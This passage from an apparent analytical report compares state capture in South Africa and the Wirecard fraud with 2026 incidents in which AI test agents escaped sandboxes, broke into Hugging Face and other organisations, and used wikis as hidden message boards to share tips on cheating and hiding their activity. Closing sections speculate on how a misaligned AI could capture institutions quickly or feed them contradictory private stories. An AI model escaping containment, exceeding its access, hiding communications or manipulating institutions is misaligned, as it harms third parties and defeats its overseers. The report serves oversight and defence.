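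| March 2016 | Deputy finance minister Mcebisi Jonas says the Guptas offered him the finance ministry; the Constitutional Court rules on Nkandla | 1 year 11 months |
| April 2016 | The main banks announce that they will stop dealing with Gupta companies | 1 year 10 months |
| November 2016 | The High Court orders the release of Madonsela's report *State of Capture* | 1 year 3 months |
| May 2017 | A parliamentary committee agrees to investigate; newspapers start publishing leaked Gupta emails | 9 months |
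| December 2017 | The High Court rejects Zuma's challenge to the report; the ANC elects Cyril Ramaphosa as leader | 2 months |
| February 2018 | The ANC recalls Zuma, and he resigns | None |

Zuma resigned about seven years after Cosatu's warning. Fujimori fell ten weeks after the broadcast of the Kouri tape. The nearest South African equivalent to that broadcast is Jonas's public statement in March 2016, and removing Zuma took another 23 months.

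Some people had known far longer. Vytjie Mentor, a former ANC member of parliament, said in March 2016 that the Guptas had offered her a ministry in 2010 if she would drop a South African Airways route to India. Themba Maseko, who ran the government's communications service, said the family had demanded state advertising for its newspaper, *The New Age*, and that Zuma had phoned to ask him to help. Maseko believed he lost his post because he refused. When the ANC invited evidence of state capture in 2016, only Maseko made a submission.

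Jonas came forward sooner. By his account, Ajay Gupta told him in October 2015 that the finance ministry was an obstacle to the family's plans, then offered him the minister's job, R600 million and R600,000 in cash if he would remove senior officials there. Jonas refused and told the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, but the public did not learn of the offer for another five months. Gupta denied under oath that he had ever met Jonas.

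One attempt at capture failed in four days. On 9 December 2015 Zuma dismissed Nene and appointed a little-known backbencher, Des van Rooyen. Before van Rooyen took office, two advisers with links to Gupta businesses reportedly visited the ministry and told its managers that they could sign authorisations for him. Fear of a credit downgrade united people inside and outside the ANC, and on 13 December Zuma gave the post to a respected former minister, Pravin Gordhan. The threat was sudden and public, and it affected everyone who borrowed or saved in rand. By contrast, contracts at Eskom and Transnet spread their costs over millions of customers and taxpayers, few of whom could have known what any one contract cost them. The success was temporary, since Zuma removed both Gordhan and Jonas in March 2017.

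### A chain of checks

No surviving institution could have ended the capture alone. The press could publish evidence but could not compel anyone to testify. Madonsela could investigate but had no police or prosecutors. Judges could issue binding orders, but only when someone brought them a case.

Nkandla was the first case to involve all of these institutions. Reporting by the *Mail & Guardian* prompted seven people to complain to Madonsela. In March 2014 she found that some of the "security" work, which included a swimming pool and an amphitheatre, had enriched Zuma unlawfully, and she told him to repay a reasonable amount. The ANC majority in Parliament accepted a report by the police minister that cleared him, partly on the grounds that firefighters could use the pool. Two opposition parties, the Democratic Alliance (DA) and the far-left Economic Freedom Fighters, then asked the Constitutional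 Court whether Parliament could overrule her. The judges held that her remedies were binding unless a court set them aside.

The ruling changed how Zuma resisted. He had largely ignored the Nkandla findings for two years, but he went to court over *State of Capture*, first to stop its publication and then to overturn its remedy. The remedy required him to set up a commission of inquiry and, since he was a subject of the investigation, to let the chief justice choose the judge who would lead it. His challenge took another 13 months, but the court had to rule on it. In December 2017 the High Court found "compelling prima facie evidence" that his relationship with the Guptas had become state capture. Its decision cleared the way for the Zondo Commission (Daily Maverick, 2018).

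The investigation also came close to lapsing. Madonsela's term was about to end, and her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, had said publicly that state capture would not be her priority, so Madonsela declared an unfinished preliminary report final. If Jonas had spoken out a year later, the complaint would have gone to Mkhwebane instead.

The legal route in South Africa needed reporters, an investigator, a litigant and a court, in that order. If each stage works with probability 0.8, the same invented figure as in the opening example, the chance that all four work is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Having several newspapers makes the reporting stage more reliable, and having two opposition parties does the same for litigation, but South Africa had only one Public Protector to investigate.

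The banks could act without this chain because they could refuse a customer without proving a crime. In 2016 they closed the Guptas' accounts. A group of cabinet ministers tried to intervene on the family's behalf. Gordhan obtained legal advice that he could not lawfully interfere. He asked the High Court to confirm this, and his court papers listed 72 suspicious transactions. The Guptas and Duduzane Zuma soon resigned as directors of Oakbay, the family's holding company.

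### Parliament and the governing party

Parliament had the clearest duty to investigate and the power to summon witnesses. The ANC majority kept refusing opposition members' requests for an inquiry, and in September 2016 it rejected a DA motion to set up a special committee. According to the Mail & Guardian, Zondo later said that the Guptas' subsequent transactions happened because Parliament had not stopped them. The campaign group OUTA blames inadequate rules that let members choose to do nothing, in *Parliament ignored state capture and failed South Africans*, a summary of its evidence to the commission.

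The members' incentives explain much of their silence. South Africans vote for party lists, so the party decides who keeps a seat. Zukiswa Rantho, an ANC member, led the committee on state companies when it finally opened an inquiry in 2017. She knew that the decision would probably harm her career, and the party left her off its list at the next election, according to Daily Maverick's *Zondo report spells out how Parliament failed us*. Dal Bó suggested party discipline as a defence against vote buying, but here it protected the people behind the capture, because their main ally led the party.

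Money from the Guptas may also have reached the opposition. In 2009 the DA's leader, Helen Zille, accepted a cheque for about R200,000 at the family's house. She maintained that it was a personal gift from someone outside the family, but the donor told a reporter that he had represented the Gupta companies. The DA still later brought some of the most damaging cases against Zuma.

### Weingast's coordination game

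Ramaphosa told the commission that the balance of power within the ANC explained Parliament's hesitation. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this kind of situation, treating the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, a ruler faces two groups and falls only if both challenge him, so he can abuse one and share the proceeds with the other.

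To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that the ruler takes 3 from group B and gives 1 of it to group A. A group that challenges him loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. If both groups challenge him, B keeps its 3 and A loses its reward.

| | B stays quiet | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | A gains 1, B loses 3 | A gains 1, B loses 4 |
| **A challenges** | A breaks even, B loses 3 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

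A does better by staying quiet whatever B does. B can foresee this, and challenging alone would only add to B's losses, so B stays quiet too.

The calculation changes if the game continues and A fears that it will be the next victim. Joining B leaves A with a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1, a difference of 2. If abandoning B exposes A to a later loss of 3 with probability *p*, A benefits from joining only when 3*p* is greater than 2, so the risk must exceed two-thirds. Without the reward, joining would leave A only 1 worse off, and a risk above one-third would be enough. With a reward of 3 − 1 = 2 or more, A would gain nothing by joining even if it were certain to be next. In each case A considers only its own future, not the harm to B.

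Two groups may fail to act even when both are losing 3. Each loses 1 if they challenge the ruler together, but a group that challenges alone loses 4. A group should challenge only if it thinks the probability that the other will join is above one-third. To be that confident, the groups need more than private anger. They must both recognise the same line, and each must expect the other to respond when the ruler crosses it. Weingast stresses that citizens' differing positions make such agreement hard to reach without central coordination. A constitution can help by stating publicly which acts call for a joint response.

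Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply a similar idea to officials who receive unlawful orders. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, an official can better predict whether colleagues will also refuse. When Zuma phoned him, Maseko could not be sure that his colleagues would refuse too.

### Whether the report and rulings were the signal

The ANC majority continued to block a parliamentary inquiry after *State of Capture* was released in November 2016. The report therefore did not work as Weingast's signal, which should have led the groups that had tolerated Zuma to turn on him soon afterward. Some of his opponents, including the banks, had acted before the report came out, and the ANC had lost control of Johannesburg, Tshwane and Nelson Mandela Bay in local elections in August 2016.

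The commission, as Daily Maverick summarises it, gives more weight to the leaked Gupta emails, which emboldened ANC members who wanted an investigation. But Rantho's committee decided to investigate on 23 May 2017, a few days before newspapers began to publish the emails, so the leaks cannot explain that decision. They can help to explain why Parliament asked four committees to investigate in the following weeks.

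The party's leadership election, due that December, fits the timing better. Ramaphosa was a likely winner, and ANC politicians had reason to join his side before the vote. Natasha Mazzone, a DA member of the committee, told the commission that Zuma's opponents in the ANC had known about the corruption and moved when they believed "they finally had enough support to carry this off". As in Weingast's model, the members acted when their estimate of how many others would join them rose.

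The report and the rulings still gave the press, the opposition and the courts an official account of scattered scandals and a common name for them, and they forced an inquiry that Zuma did not want. But they coordinated people who were already willing to oppose him. The ANC members whose support he needed withdrew it when an internal election gave them a date, an alternative leader and a reason to fear being on the losing side. Rivalry within the ANC therefore eventually helped the defenders, after years in which loyalty to the party against its rivals had protected the Guptas.

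### The Bell Pottinger campaign

The Guptas' defenders also tried to change how the public saw the accusations. When reports about the family first spread, the ANC's secretary-general, Gwede Mantashe, accused the family's critics of racism, saying they objected to the Guptas' Indian origins. In early 2016 the family's company, Oakbay, hired Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm, for about £100,000 a month.

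The firm promoted a message about "economic apartheid", and the wider campaign attacked "white monopoly capital" in speeches, articles and social media posts. The message drew on a real grievance, because apartheid had left much of the country's wealth in white hands. It let the Guptas' supporters present banks, newspapers and finance ministry officials as defenders of white privilege. Someone who believed this would see the closure of the Guptas' bank accounts as an attack on black economic progress and would have no reason to join the protest against Zuma. In Weingast's terms, the campaign made it harder for two groups to agree that the ruler had crossed a line.

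Journalists uncovered Bell Pottinger's work, and the leaked emails added detail in 2017. The DA, an opposition party, complained to Britain's public relations trade association, which Zuma could not influence. The association expelled Bell Pottinger in September. Clients left, and the firm went into administration within days.

The campaign's effect on South African opinion is harder to establish. It did not reopen the Guptas' bank accounts or keep Zuma's faction in control of the ANC. Zuma did stay in office for about two years after it began, but nobody has shown how much the campaign contributed to that. Its language also outlasted the firm. After the commission published its first volumes, The Conversation described continuing attacks on "white monopoly capital" and Ramaphosa as a fake grassroots campaign by businesspeople and their political clients. Bell Pottinger did not create the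 country's racial division or the ANC's factions, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

### Costs and prosecutions by 2026

Madonsela had recommended that the commission finish within 180 days. It began work in January 2018, needed eight extensions and delivered the last of its 5,437 pages in June 2022. February and Mirzoyev put its cost at nearly R1 billion.

Holding Zuma to account led to much greater harm. He refused to testify, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. His imprisonment set off riots in which at least 354 people died and losses reached an estimated R50 billion, according to Karabo Ngoepe in *Uncovering corruption*. Supporters of a captured institution may defend it, or its patron, long after a court has decided the facts.

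The state has done better at recovering money than at convicting people. By November 2025 it had recovered R16.4 billion in connection with state capture, about half of it through asset forfeiture. By early 2026 prosecutors had still won few major cases. A court had struck the R2.2 billion case against former Eskom executive Matshela Koko off its roll because of delays. Former Transnet executives Brian Molefe, Siyabonga Gama and Anoj Singh and former minister Malusi Gigaba faced charges over a R54 billion locomotive tender, but the court postponed their case again in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates had refused to extradite the Guptas.

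Progress has been slow partly because testimony to a commission is not automatically admissible in a criminal trial, so investigators have to rebuild each case to a higher standard of proof. The earlier damage to the prosecuting authority has also contributed, so capturing prosecutors can protect people years after their patron has gone. Still, slow progress has not always meant failure. Daily Maverick's *State Capture 2.0* said in 2023 that Gigaba was unlikely to be in the dock any time soon, but he has since appeared there. The cabinet reported that the government had completed 34 of the 60 actions it had planned in response to the commission.

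### Resistance at human speed

After Jonas spoke out, the banks took about a month to act, the Public Protector eight months, the High Court 21 months and the ANC 23. The commission finished after more than six years, and most of the main criminal cases were still open after ten. Much of this time was spent waiting for a court date, a party conference or a witness willing to speak.

The capture also ran at human speed. The Guptas had to invite officials to their house, replace board members and negotiate contracts one by one, which gave defenders years to respond. An AI that could approach hundreds of officials at once might complete a comparable capture between two party conferences, even if every surviving check worked as well as South Africa's did. Moving fast could expose the AI unless it kept each change small, since Zuma's sudden move on the finance ministry provoked the only response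 that came within days. The most useful checks against a fast-moving AI would be those that can suspend a transaction or an appointment before establishing the facts, as the banks did when they closed the Guptas' accounts.

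## Wirecard: a regulator that turned on those who raised the alarm

By February 2019, journalists and investors were warning that Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, had false accounts. That month Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Like South Africa's banks with the Guptas, BaFin acted before the facts were clear, but it acted against people who turned out to be right. Wirecard collapsed 16 months after the ban began.

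Montesinos had to pay for his help, but Wirecard seems to have won BaFin's simply by being more believable than its critics.

### What was false in the accounts

Wirecard handled card payments between shops, banks and card companies. It joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares, in September 2018 and reported revenue of €2.0 billion for that year, up from €272 million in 2010. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, examined how German authorities had supervised these accounts.

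Wirecard said that it lacked the licences required to process card payments in many countries outside the EU, and that it worked there through partner firms. The largest were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Wirecard booked as its own revenue all the fees that merchants supposedly paid these partners. It also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments. Trustees supposedly held large sums in escrow accounts as security for that promise.

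This arrangement suited a fraud because Wirecard could report profits that never reached its own bank accounts, and an outsider could confirm them only through a trustee or a bank on another continent. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion in the escrow accounts probably did not exist (reports from the later trial put the sum at €1.7 billion). It had reported total cash of €2.7 billion at the end of 2018. The presiding judge in Munich, Markus Födisch, said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the partner business was real, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

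### Five years of warnings

The *Financial Times* (FT) began a series of blog posts questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. That autumn it asked why Wirecard was paying about €340 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. The FT later reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the key company for $37 million six weeks before selling it to Wirecard as part of a $326 million package. It suspected "round-tripping", in which a company sends money to an outsider who uses it to buy the company's services, so that the accounts show sales.

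Short sellers also had doubts about Wirecard. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit when the price falls. In February 2016 a firm called Zatarra, which had never published research before, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering, relying mainly on information from 2006 to 2010.

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) and BaFin shared responsibility for checking company accounts. FREP examined them first, and BaFin could step in if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA's timeline shows how the authorities responded to the main warnings.

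| Warning | What the authorities did next |
|---|---|
| February 2016: Zatarra's report | BaFin investigates market participants for possible manipulation through short selling |
| September 2016: a whistle-blower writes to FREP about the partner business | FREP closes its examination of the 2014 accounts in December and reports no sign of error |
| February 2017: *Manager Magazin*, a German business monthly, questions the accounts | BaFin asks FREP whether the article changes its view, and FREP says no |
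| 30 January 2019: the FT reports forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin opens a market manipulation inquiry on 1 February, asks FREP to examine the accounts on 15 February and bans new short positions on 18 February |
| 29 March 2019: the FT questions whether the partners' revenue exists | BaFin files a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists on 10 April |
| 15 October 2019: the FT publishes internal Wirecard records | BaFin asks FREP to take them into account, and FREP decides to wait for a special audit |

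In 2019, BaFin did ask FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, three days before it banned short selling of the company's shares. The ban took effect at once, but FREP did not report its first finding of error until 26 June 2020, the day after Wirecard filed for insolvency.

BaFin's ban on short selling Wirecard shares was its first for a single company's stock, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Bans New Wirecard Short Sales in Unprecedented Move*. BaFin justified the ban by saying that doubts about the right price for Wirecard could spread to the wider market, as infonews.ca reported in *German market watchdog bans short-selling of Wirecard shares*. It had some grounds for concern, because the share of Wirecard's stock out on loan, a rough measure of short selling, had risen from 3.5% to 12.8% in about two weeks, according to *Germany's BaFin bans Wirecard short positions, cites negative reports*.

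The ban cost short sellers $450 million on paper in two days, Celarier (2019) reported in *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million*. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2021), in updates published by a shareholders' association, wrote that the ban strengthened investors' trust in Wirecard and undermined its critics. Two months after the ban, Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the 2018 accounts without reservation.

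### How a warning became an attack

Wirecard claimed that speculators in London and New York were working with journalists to destroy a German success. FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a draft dissent by three opposition parties in the German parliament's inquiry, describes how that claim reached BaFin. The parties write that Munich prosecutors passed on an absurd story without checking it. According to the story, FT staff wanted to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join the negative coverage, Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from Wirecard to turn the offer down, and short sellers were about to target Wirecard again.

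The main witnesses were a British drug dealer convicted of money laundering and Jan Marsalek, a member of Wirecard's own management board. A prosecutor referred to Marsalek in a fax as the "Chief Compliance Officer", but he was in charge of sales. In 2015, US authorities had asked Germany for help because they suspected he was involved in money laundering.

The story was convincing partly because some of it was true. Short sellers were betting on a fall and gained from bad news. A coordinated attack could explain the heavy short selling, but so could investors who had read the FT and believed it. BaFin had already looked for manipulation after the Zatarra report, so the idea was familiar. Because the story came from prosecutors, it looked like official information, although it was the suspect's own defence.

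The short sellers had the kind of personal motive that Madison relied on, but that motive also made them easy to discredit. A critic with nothing to gain would have been more credible, but might not have spent years studying Wirecard's accounts.

A story like this can cancel out strong evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's accounts are false, and that a critical report is five times as likely if they are false as if they are sound. One report raises the chance to about 36%, and three independent reports raise it to about 93%. If the regulator then decides that all three critics belong to one group that would have attacked the company anyway, the chance falls back to 10%. A fourth report won't raise it, because the regulator will see it as part of the same attack.

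### The banks' answer

The FT's October 2019 article was hard to dismiss because others could repeat its checks. Wirecard's internal records listed 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through Al Alam. Eight of them had stopped trading before the supposed payments, and 15 told the FT they had never heard of Al Alam. Six days after the article, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to do a special audit.

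In its report, published in April 2020, KPMG traced €85 million in payments from two of the partners. But Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for a balance of €1 billion. The company told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of falsified accounts. BaFin began investigating that statement the next day, and on 2 June it filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard for market manipulation, the same offence it had accused the journalists of 14 months earlier.

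The banks that supposedly held the missing €1.9 billion finally exposed the deception during the audit of the 2019 accounts, when they made clear that the documents confirming the balances were forged. EY told Wirecard on 16 June, and the company filed for insolvency nine days later.

Wirecard could not persuade the banks because they did not have to decide whom to trust. BaFin had to judge why Wirecard's share price was falling and what its critics wanted, and the company could influence both judgements. A bank only had to check its own records for an account, so its answer did not depend on the FT's honesty or on claims about foreign speculators.

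But the banks did not raise the alarm themselves, since they had no reason to know what Wirecard was telling its investors in Germany. Reporters and short sellers had noticed the problem years earlier, and KPMG's report had drawn attention to the missing statements. The banks could settle the matter only once someone asked them.

### What the inquiries established

ESMA found that FREP should have selected Wirecard for examination between 2016 and 2018 but had not taken the press reports seriously enough. BaFin and FREP disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules made it harder for them to share information. Within BaFin, the team responsible for company accounts did not hear about some relevant articles, even some that were followed by sharp falls in the share price. ESMA judged that both bodies had adequate staff and money.

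ESMA also found that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, which could have created a conflict of interest. BaFin had reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. ESMA considered this a risk to BaFin's independence but saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced its actions.

The review did not assess the short-selling ban, because the European Commission had asked ESMA about financial reporting. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, complained that ESMA had not looked into how BaFin handled the FT's warnings. The complaint is only partly fair, since ESMA did criticise the failure to follow up press reports about the accounts. But ESMA left out BaFin's action against the critics, and it would have had a conflict of interest in judging the ban, which it had endorsed in 2019.

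The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/22996* (2020) gave the parliamentary inquiry the broader task of finding out whether BaFin had recognised wrongdoing or should have recognised it sooner. The inquiry heard roughly 100 witnesses. Bloomberg's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021) reports that opposition members blamed the failures partly on a "siege mentality with regard to foreigners" and a longing for a national champion in digital business. Florian Toncar of the FDP said that prosecutors and BaFin had "actively intervened on the wrong side".

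The ban and the complaint against journalists are established facts. The view that hostility to foreigners caused them is an interpretation, as is the opposition's claim that the ban was unlawful. The opposition also had a political interest, because 2021 was an election year and the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor.

Simpler explanations account for part of what happened. The finance ministry (Bundesfinanzministerium) pointed out that BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group. BaFin relied on FREP, which waited for KPMG, and EY's approval reassured everyone. The opposition parties write that EY trusted the company's explanations when it should have insisted on solid proof. *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020), by Lothar Binding, a member of parliament from Scholz's party, stresses that the fraud was elaborate and also fooled the banks that lent Wirecard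 money.

All this helps to explain why the false balance survived for so long, but not why BaFin decided to file a complaint against the journalists. That decision may also have a mundane explanation. BaFin's market abuse staff were employed to look for manipulation, and a share price that falls while short selling rises looks like a possible case of it. Checking whether the critics were right about the accounts was the job of another team and another institution. Prejudice against London investors may have made the mistake easier, but BaFin could have made it without any such prejudice.

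### The trial, as of December 2026

Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020. Felix Hufeld, BaFin's president, and Elisabeth Roegele, the executive director involved in the ban, had left the regulator by the time the opposition presented its findings in June 2021.

The trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in December 2022. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, and that the evidence so far rules out an acquittal for any of the three. Prosecutors put the damage from the fraud at €3 billion.

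Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confessed and called the company's figures "synthetic fictions". Braun, in custody since July 2020, says he believed the money existed and that Marsalek and others stole it. The judges have called this speculation. Still, no document has surfaced that proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, and the message histories were missing from the phone he gave prosecutors, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reported in November 2026. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Marsalek disappeared in 2020. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

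### An AI with a private channel to each institution

Wirecard's story about the bribe named other organisations, and a call to Bloomberg or the FT would have tested it. A misaligned AI that advised many institutions in private could give each a different story. It might tell a regulator that a newspaper takes its tips from speculators, and tell the newspaper that the regulator is protecting a national champion. Neither would need to trust the AI much, because each might half believe the story already. If the newspaper then published a true warning, the regulator would see it as another attack, and its hostile response would seem to confirm what the AI had told the newspaper.

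This would be harder to expose than Bell Pottinger's campaign in South Africa, much of which appeared in public. But the private stories would contradict one another, and any two institutions that compared them might notice. Ten institutions form 45 such pairs. Confidentiality rules make comparison difficult, as they did for BaFin and FREP, which were dealing with the same accounts. Institutions could at least record where each claim about another institution came from. BaFin would then have seen that the prosecutors' tip came from the company under suspicion.

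Institutions that compare notes may learn that someone is lying but not who. To find out who, they need evidence that each can get for itself, without going through the suspect. BaFin, FREP and EY could each have asked the banks about the escrow accounts or telephoned the 34 clients. If they had all received the same answers, their opinions of the FT would no longer have mattered.

An AI could try to corrupt this evidence too, by forging a bank's reply more convincingly than Wirecard did or imitating a bank employee on the phone. Investigators would have to find the bank's contact details independently or go there in person, as FT reporters did when they visited the partners' supposed offices and found them tiny or non-existent. Even a visit would not help if the AI controlled the bank's records. Many disputes between institutions are also about motives or predictions, which bank records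 cannot settle. An AI trying to keep institutions divided would have good reason to steer their arguments towards these questions.

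## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed and who acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack another company. This incident and several others that came to light over the next two months are better evidence of how institutions respond to an AI intruder than the cases in Peru, South Africa and Germany, where the intruders were people. The comparison with capture is loose, because these agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain influence over anyone.

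### Hugging Face caught the intruder first

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, to see everything the models could do. On 8 July some of the agents found a way onto the public internet, as OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August. They collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used those details to get into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, where they took credentials, private code and some private data. They also broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did less.

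Hugging Face detected the break-in within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the first sign came from a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face shut the intruder out and told law enforcement and the public, but it did not know whose AI was responsible.

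Cotra argued that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, and Hugging Face did need it to investigate the attack. But safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim's investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm about agents inside its research network. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies compared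 records and identified the attacker within a day, whereas BaFin and FREP had struggled to share what they knew about Wirecard. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a software storage system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

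On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the storage system, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, tightened the access rules and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or see why it mattered.

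Some staff noticed the behaviour more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The people who saw it did not treat it as an emergency, and those who could have ordered a halt did not have all the information. Something similar had happened between teams at BaFin. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Incentives may also have played a part. A developer that stops a test run loses research time immediately, while much of the harm from letting it continue may fall on others. Hugging Face faced no such trade-off once it found an intruder in its own systems.

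### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI's admission set off searches by a rival developer, journalists and volunteers.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | How long that took | Who made it public | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Five days at most | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July |
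| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | 24 May | A moderator, who treated it as spam; outside researchers later recognised AI agents | 9 days for the moderator, about three months for the researchers | The researchers, through Reuters, on 4 September | The moderator deleted pages; OpenAI probably stopped the agents in June |
| OpenAI's agents leave messages on more than ten other sites | May or earlier | Outside researchers, unless OpenAI already knew | About four months | The researchers, through the press, on 9 September | OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly |
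| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Not established | Not established | Not established | OpenAI on 25 September; outside researchers added cases on 30 September | OpenAI, which was reviewing its agents' internet use |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | About three months | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and contacted the victims |

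DseWiki was a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there, exchanging tips on how to cheat at their tasks and hide what they were doing. The programmer Simon Willison dates the first of these edits to 24 May and the moderator's first clean-up to 2 June. When the moderator later began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

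The moderator had noticed the edits but had no reason to suspect an AI company. Nobody recognized the connection until late August, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and others went looking for traces of AI agents online. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and that the edits came faster than a person could type.

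Two people familiar with the matter told the same reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Other sources said that some of the company's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this to mean that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI knew even earlier, by 22 June, more than ten weeks before the public did.

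Once the wiki was public, others could search for the same usernames and strings of text elsewhere. Within five days, six sets of investigators had found more than ten further sites, including a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher and link shorteners run by two universities. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told them that OpenAI had not contacted him. The agents had also used other people's access keys to query the FBI's public crime-statistics site, but they did not break into any private FBI database, according to researchers quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

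On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Five days later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described two crude, failed hacking attempts, on the Education Department and Canada's national archives. They also found aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. They found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. These cases are therefore much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, though they involved far more powerful institutions.

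### The victims who noticed nothing

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the earliest incident to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest one stopped.

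Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the break-in. Elsewhere in the same post it wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but only two cases are confirmed because it had not yet reached the third. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, so exceptional skill does not explain why the victims missed the intrusions.

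In one of the three incidents, an automatic defence partly worked. A model published a malicious software package on a public registry, whose security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. The registry removed the package without uncovering the larger intrusion.

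### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members, including Cotra, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

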